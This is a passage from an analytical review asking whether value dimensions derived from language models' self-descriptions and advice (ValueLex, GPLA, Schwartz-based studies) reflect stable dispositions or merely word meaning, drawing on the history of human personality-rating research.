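# Do value dimensions extracted from language models' self-descriptions reflect dispositions or word meaning?

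## How value dimensions are drawn from what models say about themselves

A value dimension is a factor that summarises a group of value words, such as "fair", "equal" and "just", whose ratings rise and fall together across respondents. Psychologists have built such dimensions from people's answers for decades, and researchers have recently done the same with large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They collect answers from many models, or from the same models under many different instructions, and use statistical analysis to reduce them to a handful of dimensions. For example, *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports five: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

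Researchers usually derive value dimensions from a model's descriptions of its own values or traits, which can be ratings, chosen words or free text. It is an open question how closely the patterns in these descriptions relate to the model's behavior.

### Values, traits and dispositions

Researchers in this area study both values and personality traits, which are distinct. Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi, in *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, describe traits as relatively stable patterns in how people behave, think and feel, and values as broad life goals that people consider important and that guide their judgements and actions. In their example, people are called creative only if they do creative things, but they can value creativity and want to be creative without ever acting on it. Pooling 60 studies of people, they found consistent links between traits and values, though most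 were not large.

Even when a stated value correlates with behaviour, the strength of the correlation varies. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier results on how much importance people give to tradition. This importance correlated with matching behaviour a year later at .63 near the top of the importance range (the 90th percentile) and at .22 near the bottom (the 10th).

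A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, whatever the person or model says about itself. Traits are close to dispositions by definition, but a value is a motive, which may or may not lead to a disposition. Much of the available evidence concerns traits, and even if a model's answers about its traits match its behaviour, its answers about its values may not.

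### The lexical hypothesis

The usual method for finding dimensions rests on the lexical hypothesis, the assumption that the important differences between individuals end up in words, so researchers can find them by studying vocabulary. Goldberg, in *The structure of phenotypic personality traits*, suggests that the Victorian scientist Francis Galton may have been among the first to recognise it. The method appeals partly because a dictionary is finite and its compilers had no stake in psychological theory, whereas anyone can keep writing questionnaire items and nobody could say whether a given set covers the field. Researchers have since applied the approach to emotion, morality and values as well as personality, as *From Affect to Values* recounts.

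Saucier and Goldberg, two leading practitioners of the lexical approach, set out its premises in *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors* (2001). They hold that personality words describe surface characteristics rather than underlying causes, and they do not assume in advance that these characteristics are stable. They therefore do not treat a lexical factor as a disposition by default, and showing that it is one requires separate evidence.

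They also hold that an attribute with many loosely synonymous words must matter to the people who speak the language, and should therefore appear as a factor. This is seen as a strength in research on humans, but it also raises the worry that a factor may reflect only word meaning, since a dense cluster of near-synonyms could produce one even if the respondents didn't differ in any lasting way.

People developed English words for character, such as "generous" and "bold", to tell other people apart, so there is less reason to expect these words to capture how language models really differ. Ye and colleagues partly address this problem by collecting value words from text that models wrote instead of from dictionaries, but the models learned those words from people.

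### From a word list to factors

Most lexical studies of values follow the same four steps, which Ye and colleagues list:

1. Researchers collect value words, mostly from dictionaries and thesauruses.
2. They cut the list, dropping synonyms, ambiguous words and words that few people use.
3. They have respondents rate themselves or one another on the words that remain.
4. They correlate every word with every other across respondents, and use factor analysis (or its close relative, principal component analysis) to explain the many correlations by a few unobserved variables. They then name each factor after the words most closely tied to it.

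Researchers cut the list of words drastically. In the English-language work that Saucier and Goldberg review, the psychologist Norman and his team started with 18,125 terms for describing people and kept roughly 2,800 that named stable traits. Goldberg reduced these to 1,710 and later to 540. University students then described themselves and others with the 540 words, and analysis of their descriptions produced the "Big Five": extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect.

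The choice of words and the treatment of the ratings both affect which dimensions researchers find. Saucier (2007), in *Crucial Semantic and Linguistic Aspects of Personality*, looked at several studies with wider word lists, which included many words for moods or many highly evaluative words. None of them found the Big Five when the researchers extracted five factors. Solutions with only one or two factors held up much better across word lists. In a Turkish study by Goldberg and Somer, the Big Five appeared after the researchers rescaled each respondent's ratings to the same average and spread, but not in the raw ratings. A report of "five dimensions" therefore depends partly on the respondents and partly on how the researchers built the list and prepared the data.

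The third step is awkward with models because factor analysis needs many respondents who differ from one another, and there are few independently trained models. Ye and colleagues combined each of 33 models with each of 21 prompts that steer a model towards particular values, and treated the 693 combinations as respondents.

### A worked example with four words

Suppose several hundred respondents rate how well four words describe them. The ratings correlate at .8 within each pair of similar words and at .1 across the pairs:

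| | fair | just | bold | adventurous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fair | 1 | .8 | .1 | .1 |
| just | .8 | 1 | .1 | .1 |
| bold | .1 | .1 | 1 | .8 |
| adventurous | .1 | .1 | .8 | 1 |

Principal component analysis finds weighted sums of the words that capture as much of the variance as possible. The variance each sum captures is an eigenvalue of the matrix. Each word contributes one unit of variance, so the eigenvalues add up to 4. The first sum weights all four words equally, and its eigenvalue is 1 + .8 + .1 + .1 = 2.0. The second sets fair and just against bold and adventurous, and its eigenvalue is 1 + .8 − .1 − .1 = 1.6. The remaining two capture only the differences within each pair (fair minus just, bold minus adventurous), and each has an eigenvalue of 1 − .8 = 0.2. The first two sums therefore capture 3.6 of the 4 units, or 90% of the variance, and most researchers would keep those two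 as factors.

These two sums are hard to name, so researchers usually rotate them, which moves the axes without changing the total variance they explain. After rotation, fair and just each have a loading of about .95 on one factor and .05 on the other, where a loading is the strength of the link between an item and a factor. Bold and adventurous have the reverse loadings. A researcher would then call the factors "justice" and "daring". Published results can look similar. In the system of Ye and colleagues, Equity (.89) and Equality (.83) load on one factor, and Boldness and Adventure (both .80) load on another.

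The .8 could have come about in at least two ways, however.

Respondents might differ in lasting tendencies. Some are more even-handed than others in what they do, and both words pick up that difference with some error. Write $F$ for a respondent's even-handedness, scaled to variance 1, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ for independent errors, also with variance 1:

$$\text{fair} = \sqrt{.8}\,F + \sqrt{.2}\,e_1 \qquad \text{just} = \sqrt{.8}\,F + \sqrt{.2}\,e_2$$

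The two ratings then correlate at .8. A second tendency, $G$, produces the same correlation between the ratings for bold and adventurous. $F$ and $G$ correlate weakly, at .125, which produces the correlation of .1 between ratings from different pairs.

The same correlations could arise if no respondent had any such tendency. A model might answer 6 out of 7 for "fair" because of random sampling or the prompt's wording, then answer 5 or 6 for "just" because the words mean nearly the same thing. Another respondent might answer 3 for "fair" and stay near 3 for "just". This can happen even if the model doesn't see its earlier answer, because prompt wording that raises the rating for one word will tend to raise it for a near-synonym. Replacing $F$ in the equations with $A$, the arbitrary answer, leaves the correlations, eigenvalues and loadings unchanged. Adding respondents wouldn't help distinguish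 the two explanations, since a larger sample only estimates the same matrix more precisely.

Research on humans gives some reason to take seriously the possibility that these dimensions reflect word meaning. Saucier and Goldberg describe a 1987 study by Peabody in which four college students judged how similar trait words were in meaning, without describing anybody. Such judgements yield semantic structure, the pattern of similarity in meaning among words. Analysis of the students' judgements produced the Big Five, plus a small sixth factor that Peabody labelled "Values".

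### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of a measure. Studies of this kind often report internal consistency, the degree to which respondents answer the items on one scale alike. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha, which in its standardised form depends only on the number of items $k$ and their average correlation $\bar r$:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

For a scale made of fair and just, $k$ is 2 and $\bar r$ is .8, so alpha is .89, well above the conventional threshold of .7. Alpha would be the same whether the answers came from lasting tendencies or from arbitrary choices that the respondent repeats. Asking the same questions again later helps somewhat to distinguish the two, because arbitrary answers that come from random sampling should not recur. But arbitrary answers that come from a fixed quirk of a model's training would recur, even though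 they have nothing to do with its conduct.

A measure is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. For dispositions, the relevant kind of validity is predictive validity, the degree to which a score predicts behaviour measured separately. For example, the fair–just score should predict how evenly a respondent divides money between two strangers if the ratings reflect even-handedness, but not if they are arbitrary.

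### Schwartz's circle of human values

Psychologists can also start from a theory of values instead of a dictionary, and most studies of model values have borrowed Shalom Schwartz's. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz distinguishes ten values by their goals: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, have compatible motives, while values on opposite sides conflict. For example, pursuing personal success tends to get in the way of helping others. Two axes summarise the circle: self-enhancement versus self-transcendence, and openness to change versus conservation. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the same circle into 19 narrower values in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*. Researchers typically produce the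 circle with multidimensional scaling, which places similar items close together on a map, rather than factor analysis, as Pellert, Lechner and colleagues explain in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025). Schwartz defended his theory-driven approach against lexical researchers in *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures* (2017).

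### Structure and scores

Schwartz distinguishes value structure, the circular arrangement of values, from value hierarchies, the relative importance of the values to each individual. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* briefly describes this distinction. Schwartz reports evidence for the same circle in samples from 67 nations, even though people can differ substantially in which values they put first.

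Work on language models needs a similar separation, but it also has to account for behaviour. The question about structure is whether words that group together correspond to behaviours that group together. The question about scores is whether a model's position on a dimension corresponds to how that model behaves.

Either could hold without the other. Suppose that models which divide money evenly also apply rules evenly, and that models which take one sort of gamble also take other sorts. The grouping of the four words would then match behaviour, but a model that rates itself 6 on fairness might still divide money no more evenly than one that rates itself 3. This is plausible because people built the vocabulary by watching one another, so it may reflect fairly well which behaviours go together, and a model can reproduce those groupings without rating itself accurately.

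Scores can also be useful when the proposed structure is wrong. A model's fair–just score might predict how evenly it divides money, even if how evenly it divides money is unrelated to how consistently it punishes cheats in a game. The score would be useful, but the claim that a single tendency called "justice" lies behind both behaviours would be false. Researchers can start testing scores with one well-measured behaviour across a range of models, but to test structure they have to measure many behaviours and see which of them go together.

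### Three readings

If the dimensions reflect dispositions, models differ in stable tendencies to behave, and their self-descriptions report those tendencies well enough for factor analysis to recover them. If the dimensions reflect word meaning, value words group together because they mean similar things or because the respondent assumes they belong together, as human raters do when they rely on an implicit personality theory. The dimensions would then describe the vocabulary rather than the respondents. A third possibility is that the dimensions reflect response habits, such as a bias towards one end of the scale, or a character that developers have trained the model to present.

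These readings are compatible. Word meaning mainly affects how values group into dimensions, while the way developers train a model to describe itself mainly affects its scores on those dimensions, so both could shape the results.

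## The case for dispositions: value systems built from model outputs

ValueLex (2024) and the Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach (GPLA, 2025) provide the strongest case that value dimensions describe lasting differences between models. Both take their value words from text that models wrote and look for structure in the models' output. By contrast, scoring models on Schwartz's ten values produces ten scores whether or not the models differ in ten ways. Dimensions that emerge from models' writing and then predict their behavior would be much better evidence.

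### ValueLex: asking models to list their values

Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Norms*, assumed that the lexical hypothesis holds for language models, so that the values that matter in a model surface as single words. Their method, ValueLex, has five steps:

1. They took more than 30 models, including GPT-4, Gemini and several versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, and ran each under various sampling settings, which control how random the output is. They counted the combinations as 525 respondents.
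2. They gave the respondents 15 differently worded requests, such as "List the words that most accurately represent your value system." Matching rules and GPT-4 then picked the value words out of the replies. This produced 43,884 words, which came down to 197 distinct terms.
3. They ran a factor analysis on which words tend to occur together and used the eigenvalues to decide how many dimensions to keep.
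4. They converted the words into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with similar meanings lie close together) and grouped them with an algorithm called k-means.
5. GPT-4 read the words in each group and gave the group a name.

The three resulting dimensions were Competence, which covers words like "accuracy", "efficiency" and "wisdom"; Character, which covers "empathy", "kindness" and "patience"; and Integrity, which covers "fairness", "transparency" and "accountability".

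The fourth step groups the words by meaning, by design. K-means places a few points among the embeddings, assigns each word to its nearest point, moves each point to the average of its words, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It doesn't use any information about which model produced which word, so the same words copied from a dictionary would form the same groups. If the factor analysis had found that models which list "accuracy" also tend to list "kindness", perhaps because some developers train hard for both, that would be a discovery about models. But k-means would tend to separate the two words again because they mean different things. GPT-4 then names the groups from the words alone, so the names summarise meaning too.

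The factor analysis in the third step does use the models' answers, but it has a related problem. Words can occur together in those answers because people often list them together. For example, a model that has just written "honesty, integrity" is likely to write "respect" next.

The best defense of ValueLex is that the lists differ with training. Biedma and colleagues also ran the procedure on pretrained models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. These 183 respondents produced 564 distinct words, which yielded four dimensions close to Schwartz's. A pretrained Llama listed family, happiness, money and religion among its values, while Tulu 2, a model tuned to follow instructions, listed confidentiality, competence, integrity, objectivity and respect. English is the same for both models, so the difference must come from the models.

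I think this reply succeeds in showing that the choice of words carries information about models, but it doesn't rescue the three dimensions.

K-means returns different groups when it is given different words, so the contrast between pretrained and tuned models is in their vocabulary, not in how their values relate to each other. Training a model to present itself as a professional assistant would change its list of words whether or not it changed the model's behavior.

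Biedma and colleagues also scored models on the finished dimensions with a sentence completion test. Models continued 50 openings such as "My greatest fear…", and GPT-4 rated how well each continuation fitted each dimension. Its ratings agreed well with those of human raters (a weighted kappa of .8, where 1 is perfect). Pretrained models scored neutral, tuned models scored higher, and larger models leaned more towards Competence. The models' outputs do differ, but it's unclear what the differences describe. Given the opening "I…", Tulu 2 wrote that it likes to spend its free time reading books. A model has no free time, so the sentence describes a plausible person better than it describes Tulu 2.

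### GPLA: reading values from advice

GPLA keeps the lexical hypothesis but replaces most of the procedure. The main change is that it never asks a model to rate or list its values. The reasons come from *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, in which Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) gave 17 models standard questionnaires. Scores on nearly all of Schwartz's values correlated positively across models, even for pairs that should conflict, such as power and benevolence, probably because some models rate everything highly. Subtracting each model's average rating, the usual correction for people, did not restore the expected pattern. Models' forced choices also often differ from what they write freely, and users mostly see free text.

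The team therefore built a tool, Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV), that infers values from ordinary answers. GPLA uses it as follows:

1. Ye and colleagues gathered model-written text from four collections, including answers to requests for advice and replies from a safety dataset. A language model cut the text into "perceptions", short statements that each express one attitude, such as a belief that everyone deserves equal rights.
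2. Another model, Kaleido, named the values behind each perception.
3. The team removed near-duplicates by word overlap and embedding similarity, keeping whichever word was more frequent. This cut 1,183 candidate values to 123.
4. For each of the 123 values, a language model wrote a question of the kind users ask, for example whether to choose a career one loves or one that pays well. All 693 respondents answered all the questions. ValueLlama, a version of Llama 3 8B that the team had fine-tuned, then judged whether each perception in the answers was relevant to each value and whether it supported or opposed it.
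5. Principal component analysis reduced the 123 sets of scores to a few factors.

The score for one perception on one value is the probability ValueLlama gives to "support" minus the probability it gives to "oppose":

$$w = p(\text{support}) - p(\text{oppose})$$

Each perception is scored from −1 to 1 on a value, and a respondent's score on that value is the average over all relevant perceptions. The eigenvalues levelled off at the fifth or sixth component, and Ye and colleagues kept five components because those were reliable. They also dropped values that made the component structure less clear or lowered reliability, which left 92 values.

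| Factor | Values | Sample loadings | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | 43 | Equity .89, Empathy .89, Teamwork .87 | .96 |
| Risk-taking | 24 | Challenge .81, Thrill-seeking .73, Stability −.70 | .92 |
| Rule-following | 15 | Realism .71, Order .69, Prudence .68 | .84 |
| Self-competence | 6 | Confidence .60, Impact .53, Achievement .46 | .76 |
| Rationality | 4 | Objectivity .71, Evidence-based .65, Logic .62 | .72 |

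All five alphas pass the usual threshold of .7, but they mostly track the length of the scales. Solving the formula for standardised alpha for the average correlation between items gives

$$\bar r = \frac{\alpha}{k - (k-1)\,\alpha}$$

which is about .34 for social responsibility and .39 for rationality. The 43 values in the first factor hang together no more tightly than the four in the last.

Some features of this system support the disposition reading. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality correlate positively with one another and negatively with risk-taking, and these are not simply synonyms and antonyms. Rationality correlates below .5 with each of Schwartz's ten values, so the system doesn't just rename Schwartz's circle of values. The questions also ask for advice, so the answers sample what a model does for users. This strengthens the case for dispositions but makes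 GPLA's results weaker evidence about self-descriptions in the strict sense, since a recommendation to take the well-paid career doesn't describe the model that gives it.

### GPLA's objections to ValueLex

In an appendix, Ye and colleagues argue that ValueLex's direct requests invite socially acceptable answers. They found no word in its lists close to achievement, self-direction or hedonism, although models readily express all three when they give advice. They also argue that changing the sampling settings does little to change a model's values, so the 525 respondents are less varied than the number suggests. Both points seem right, the second because a model sampled at two temperatures is more like one person asked twice than like two people.

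Their test of the ValueLex correlations is less convincing. They matched each ValueLex word to the most similar of Schwartz's values and checked how often the values occurred together. Apart from achievement and power, the pattern mostly contradicted Schwartz's circle, and they concluded that words occurring together need not reflect a true correlation between values. But this assumes that the human circle is correct for models, when the argument for GPLA is that models may need their own value system. The result is also hard to explain if the lists reflect only word meaning. Pellert and colleagues found that embeddings alone can recover value dimensions, so lists that followed only meaning should have come closer to the circle.

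GPLA is not fully independent of ValueLex either. Of its 1,183 candidate values, 745 appear in the ValueLex lists. However, the filtering favoured frequent words, and those lists supplied only about 4% of all occurrences.

### How well the five factors hold up

Ye and colleagues built the system on half of the data and tested its structure on the other half with confirmatory factor analysis, which assigns each value to a factor in advance and measures how well that arrangement reproduces the observed correlations. The fit was poor. The comparative fit index (CFI), where 0 is no better than assuming that no values correlate and 1 is perfect, was .68, and researchers usually want at least .90. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), a measure of misfit, was .12, above the usual limit of about .08.

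Ye and colleagues stress that Schwartz's systems fit the data worse than the new system, with a CFI of .56 for the four broad values and .23 for the ten narrower ones. But both had slightly better RMSEAs than the new system (.10 and .11). The comparison also favored the new system, because its five factors came from the same kind of data used in the test, while the words representing each of Schwartz's values were selected using an embedding model. And since each model appears 21 times in the data, a random half will contain most of the models in the other half.

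Long questionnaires for humans often miss these thresholds too, because their items rarely belong to only one factor. Still, GPLA's poor fit means that five separate factors leave much of the pattern unexplained, so there is little reason to treat five as the number of values that models have. The poor fit doesn't favour word meaning over dispositions.

The consistency result at first looks like stronger evidence for dispositions, because a disposition has to persist across situations. Ye and colleagues measured the values of 17 models under a default prompt in two very different situations, once from answers to psychometric questions and once from answers to the hostile requests in SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark. The correlation between a model's two profiles averaged .87, ranging from .19 for an early Mistral 7B to .99 for Llama 2 7B.

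The correlation is calculated across values within one model. If every model scores high on social responsibility and low on risk-taking, profiles from different models will correlate as highly as two profiles from the same model. The Schwartz scores that Ye and colleagues published in 2024 for the same 17 models suggest that the models have similar profiles. All 17 scored as supporting achievement, benevolence and universalism and opposing conformity. Across the ten values, the profiles of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemma 7B correlate at .98, and the less similar profiles of Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B still correlate at .90. These correlations are about as high as those between one model's profiles from the two sets of prompts, though the comparison is indirect because it uses Schwartz's values and a single set of questions. Evidence for dispositions that distinguish models would have to show that a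 model's two profiles resemble each other more than they resemble other models' profiles. The average of .87 can't show this because it only compares each model with itself.

The shared profile depends on the method used to measure it. Questionnaire studies tend to find that models favour conformity and reject achievement, according to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025). GPV's results from free text show the reverse. The studies used different models, but a reversal on both values suggests that the two methods don't measure the same tendency.

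Ye and colleagues also report that models with more consistent values are safer, with a correlation of .73. The correlation depends on the early Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen1.5 1.8B, which are the three least consistent models and also the three least safe. Among the other 14 models, it is about −.03.

### Predicting safety

The most direct evidence for dispositions is that the five factors predict which models are safer. Ye and colleagues gave a linear classifier the value scores of two models and had it guess which of them had the higher SALAD-Bench safety score. If $s_i$ is a weighted sum of model $i$'s value scores, the classifier puts the probability that model $i$ is safer than model $j$ at

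$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}$$

It was right 87% of the time with the five factors, compared with 81% with Schwartz's four broad values and 74% with the ten narrower ones. The weights also make sense. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality raised a model's predicted safety, while risk-taking and self-competence lowered it.

These margins are small given how little data there is. Each test set had four models, which make six pairs, so 87% accuracy is about 5.2 correct pairs and 81% is about 4.9. The team repeated the test on 30 random splits, but all were drawn from the same 17 models, six of which are Qwen1.5 models of different sizes. The accuracies varied by 9 to 16 points from split to split.

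A bigger concern is that the safety scores and the value scores both come from answers to the same benchmark's prompts. The safety scores are the benchmark's published ones, while the value scores come from new answers the team collected using 100 of its prompts. When a model refuses to explain how to hurt someone, the benchmark counts the answer as safe, and GPV is likely to score the same kind of refusal as support for responsibility and rules. The classifier is therefore predicting how a model responds to harmful requests from other responses it gave to such requests.

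Ye and colleagues suggest as much in the 2024 paper, where they attribute GPV's predictive success to measuring values in the specific context and write that models "may not be treated as monolithic entities." That view is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim about dispositions, which should carry over from one context to another. A cleaner test would be to predict a model's safety from the values in its everyday advice. The team already had both sets of measurements for all 17 models.

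The prediction still seems non-trivial. The classifier has to rank unseen models from five numbers, so the value labels seem to preserve something real about how models respond. This supports the scores, but it is much weaker evidence for the five dimensions, because other dimensions do equally well. In the 2024 paper, the same procedure reached 86% with Geert Hofstede's scheme for comparing national cultures. Hofstede's dimensions include masculinity and power distance, and few people would conclude from this result that language models differ in masculinity.

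In the same paper, scores from questionnaires in which models rate themselves reached an accuracy of at most 57%, when guessing would give 50%. This result matters more for self-descriptions than the success of GPLA, which doesn't show that self-reports work. We need tests against independent behaviour to find out whether self-ratings do better elsewhere.

Ye and colleagues also trained a model towards a target profile on each value system. The five factors gave slightly better results than Schwartz's values on harmlessness (−1.26 against −1.40) and helpfulness (2.16 against 2.13). This suggests that the factors are a usable training signal, but this could be true even if existing models did not differ along them.

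### The language model that assigns the labels

Every score in GPLA depends on ValueLlama, and word meaning can also affect the scores at this step. ValueLlama evaluates each perception against all 123 values, so a sentence about equal rights will probably count as support for equity, equality, justice and rights. If one answer contains such a sentence, all four scores go up together, just as a single arbitrary answer raised both "fair" and "just" in the four-word example. Such overlap is common. When Ye and colleagues checked 512 real conversations between people and chatbots, the average conversation touched on 47.6 of the 123 values.

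ValueLlama also learned from human sources which values go together. Its training data include items from 44 psychological inventories, paired with the values that psychologists wrote them to measure. In the 2024 paper, the team suggest that ValueLlama "learns the correlations between different values" and uses them to produce more coherent measurements. They count this as an advantage, but it is a serious problem for determining what the dimensions measure, because the labeller may be supplying the structure that the factor analysis then finds. This resembles an implicit personality theory, but in the model doing the rating rather than the model under study.

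On questionnaire items it had not seen, ValueLlama labeled relevance correctly 90% of the time and direction 91.5% of the time. Longer and messier text is harder to label. When the team compared GPV with an established tool that counts value words on 791 blogs written by people, the two tools' scores for the same broad value correlated at only .04 to .09. The word-counting tool is crude and may explain much of the disagreement, but correlations this low give little support to either tool.

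ValueLlama applies the same rules to every respondent, so if one model scores higher than another on equity, the two models must have written different things. This is a good defence of the scores but not of the structure found among them, because a labeller that treats all respondents alike can still make equity and equality scores rise and fall together. Measuring equity from one set of answers and equality from another would remove the effect of shared sentences, but not the effect of the labeller's learned associations.

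### Separate models, or one model playing many people?

One of GPLA's 21 prompts is the default, "You are a helpful assistant." The other 20 each assign a value, for example by telling the model to answer as an assistant that desires "obeying all rules and laws" or "having an exciting life". So 660 of the 693 respondents are models answering in an assigned role. Two of the five factors, rule-following and risk-taking, closely resemble these instructions.

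A model playing a rule-abiding character has to predict what such a character would say about order, prudence or adventure, and it can draw on everything in its training text about people. Other models were trained on much the same text and will make similar predictions. The correlations may therefore reflect what models have learned about people rather than how models differ.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the scores on two values vary partly between models, with variance $V_M$ and correlation $r_M$, and partly between prompts, with variance $V_P$ and correlation $r_P$. If both values have the same variances and nothing else affects the scores, the correlation across all respondents is

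$$r = \frac{V_M\,r_M + V_P\,r_P}{V_M + V_P}$$

If boldness and order were unrelated across models ($r_M = 0$) but strongly opposed across characters ($r_P = -.8$), and the prompts accounted for 80% of the variance, the overall correlation would be −.64. Factor analysis would place boldness and order at opposite ends of one dimension, even though a model's boldness would not predict its orderliness.

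The prompts come from *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025), which shows that this problem occurs in practice. Rozen and colleagues gave six models a 57-item questionnaire on Schwartz's 19 narrower values, 300 times under each of several prompts. With the plain questionnaire, answers barely varied between runs, and models answered items about the same value inconsistently. GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first, whereas people rank it 16th, and ranked caring for those close to oneself 18th, whereas people rank it first.

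The results changed when the team added one value to the prompt, a method it calls value anchoring. For example, the team might ask a model to answer as a person who cares about "protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution". The correlations between values then closely matched the human pattern, at .87 to .95. The team also mapped the values in two dimensions and measured the squared distance from the human map. This distance was between .42 and .92 with the plain questionnaire and between .10 and .23 with anchoring. Giving the model a name or a demographic profile usually helped less.

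Rozen and colleagues also worked out why anchoring has this effect. The model gives the anchored value its highest score, gives high scores to neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle, and gives the lowest scores to those on the far side. The scores form a wave around the circle in every model except Gemma 2 9B. The models scored the other 18 values based on the one in the anchor, and they weren't simply repeating an item, because the anchors use wording from a different questionnaire.

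This is important for GPLA because the team analysed each model separately. A single model produced a whole population with human-like value structure, so that structure can't describe differences between models. In an earlier version of *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) concluded that models can't be treated as individuals with a coherent set of priorities.

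Defenders of GPLA can reasonably reply that people constantly give models roles, so behaviour under roles is part of how models behave in practice. How much a model's responses change when someone tells it to love risk could be a stable tendency that matters for safety. But measuring that tendency would require comparing the size of the change across models, and pooling all 693 respondents mixes it with the content of the roles.

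Varying the situation while keeping the character the same would also help. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) places each survey question in 625 contexts, which combine four features of the situation with five settings each. If a model kept the same priorities across all of them, that would be stronger evidence of a disposition. However, the study can't show which dimensions models have, because it converts answers into Schwartz's ten values using weights fixed beforehand.

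The other reply is that the structure also appears without roles. When Ye and colleagues applied GPV to 17 models under default prompts, neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle correlated positively and distant ones negatively. This is the best evidence that the structure exists between models, but it depends on labels from ValueLlama, which had already learned how values relate. Rozen and colleagues avoided the need for a labeller by using questionnaires, but they needed the roles. When the same 17 models answered questionnaires with neither roles nor a labeller, the circle disappeared and almost all the values correlated positively.

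That last result is only weak evidence that the structure is absent. Seventeen models are very few for estimating correlations among ten values, two of the models gave almost no usable answers to the Schwartz questionnaire, and a tendency to rate everything highly could hide a real pattern. But the disposition reading still lacks a clear case in which value structure appears in comparisons between models and could not have come from an assigned role or a trained labeller.

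## The case for word meaning: the dispute over human personality ratings

Psychologists faced a similar problem with human raters in the 1960s. The usual personality factors kept appearing even when raters knew almost nothing about the people they rated, and even when there was nobody to rate. The dispute that followed lasted more than two decades. It was about personality traits rather than values, and mostly about ratings of other people rather than self-ratings. But both the word-meaning reading of models' value dimensions and the best replies to that reading come from this dispute.

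### Familiar factors from strangers' ratings

An implicit personality theory is a rater's set of beliefs about which traits go together. Someone who thinks that talkative people tend to be adventurous may rate a talkative colleague as adventurous without having seen the colleague do anything adventurous. If most raters share this belief, ratings of "talkative" and "adventurous" will correlate across colleagues, and factor analysis will put them on one factor, even if the traits themselves are unrelated.

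In *Are personality factors raters' conceptual factors?* (1964), Stanley Mulaik had raters apply trait scales to real people, stereotypes and trait words, and found much the same factors each time. A year later, the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade reported that judgements of how similar trait words are in meaning could reproduce structures that psychologists had found in ratings of people.

The best-known result comes from Passini and Norman's *A universal conception of personality structure?* (1966). Students who had spent less than 15 minutes in a room together, without talking, rated one another on 20 trait scales. Their ratings produced the same five factors as ratings by people who knew each other well. Nobody can learn how conscientious a stranger is from 15 minutes of silence together, so the students must have inferred most of their answers from appearance and from their beliefs about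 people.

The choice of scales probably helped. Peabody and Goldberg (1989), in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, point out that Norman chose those 20 scales as the clearest markers of the five factors, four for each, and left out scales that fell between factors. With such a list, the factors tend to keep the same positions in later analyses.

Close friends' ratings may still carry information about a person even if strangers' ratings don't. Norman and Goldberg found in *Raters, ratees, and randomness in personality structure* (1966) that raters agree more about a person when they know the person better, while the factors hardly change. Finding a clean set of factors therefore gives little reason to think that the raters knew anything about the people they rated.

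A language model that rates itself in a new conversation partly resembles these students because it usually has no record of what it did in other conversations. Training may have given it some knowledge of its own tendencies, but it has certainly been trained on an enormous amount of text about which traits go together in people.

### The systematic distortion hypothesis

Richard Shweder and D'Andrade turned the suspicion into a stronger claim, the systematic distortion hypothesis. On their account, people who rate someone from memory confuse which behaviours occur together with which behaviours have names with similar meanings. Romer and Revelle (1984) recount in *Personality Traits* that Shweder even took such errors to indicate "the absence of a concept of correlation in normal adults". Shweder and D'Andrade denied that stable differences between people are organised into the traits that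 observers believe in, but they didn't deny that such differences exist.

To test the hypothesis, researchers need three matrices for the same behaviour categories, such as "advises", "criticises" and "jokes":

- **Behaviour.** Observers watch a group of people and record each act as it happens. The researchers count the acts and correlate the categories across people.
- **Memory.** The observers later rate each person on the same categories, and the researchers correlate those ratings.
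- **Meaning.** Judges say how similar the categories are in meaning, without describing anyone.

Eight categories make 28 pairs, so each matrix contains 28 separate numbers. Correlating the numbers from two matrices shows how closely their patterns match. The memory matrix should resemble the behaviour matrix if observers remember accurately, and the meaning matrix if they rely on what the words mean.

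Shweder and D'Andrade reviewed seven studies in 1979, comparing how behaviours went together in ratings made from memory, in observed behaviour, and in the meanings of the words for them. On average, the memory ratings correlated at .75 with meaning but at only .25 with observed behaviour, and observed behaviour correlated at .26 with meaning. Shweder's reanalysis of Theodore Newcomb's observations of 30 boys at a summer camp shows the gap clearly. Boys who loudly expressed delight or disapproval were hardly more likely than others to talk a lot at the table (a correlation of .08). In the observers' later ratings, the same two behaviours correlated at .92.

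These figures look terrible for the raters, but random error in the behaviour counts could explain part of the gap. Error in one of two measures multiplies their correlation by the square root of that measure's reliability. If behaviour really matched meaning at .75, the counts would need a reliability of about .12 to bring this down to .26:

$$.75 \times \sqrt{.12} \approx .26$$

That is very low, though conceivable for the smallest data sets. In a 1980 study by Shweder and D'Andrade, the behavioural correlations came from four members of one family.

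Shweder's use of another of Newcomb's data sets also raises doubts. Semin and Krahé (1988), in *Explaining perceived cross-situational consistency*, note that the overall pattern in the data didn't seem to support the hypothesis. The supportive result came from reanalysing 33 of the 110 correlations.

### What the behaviour counts leave out

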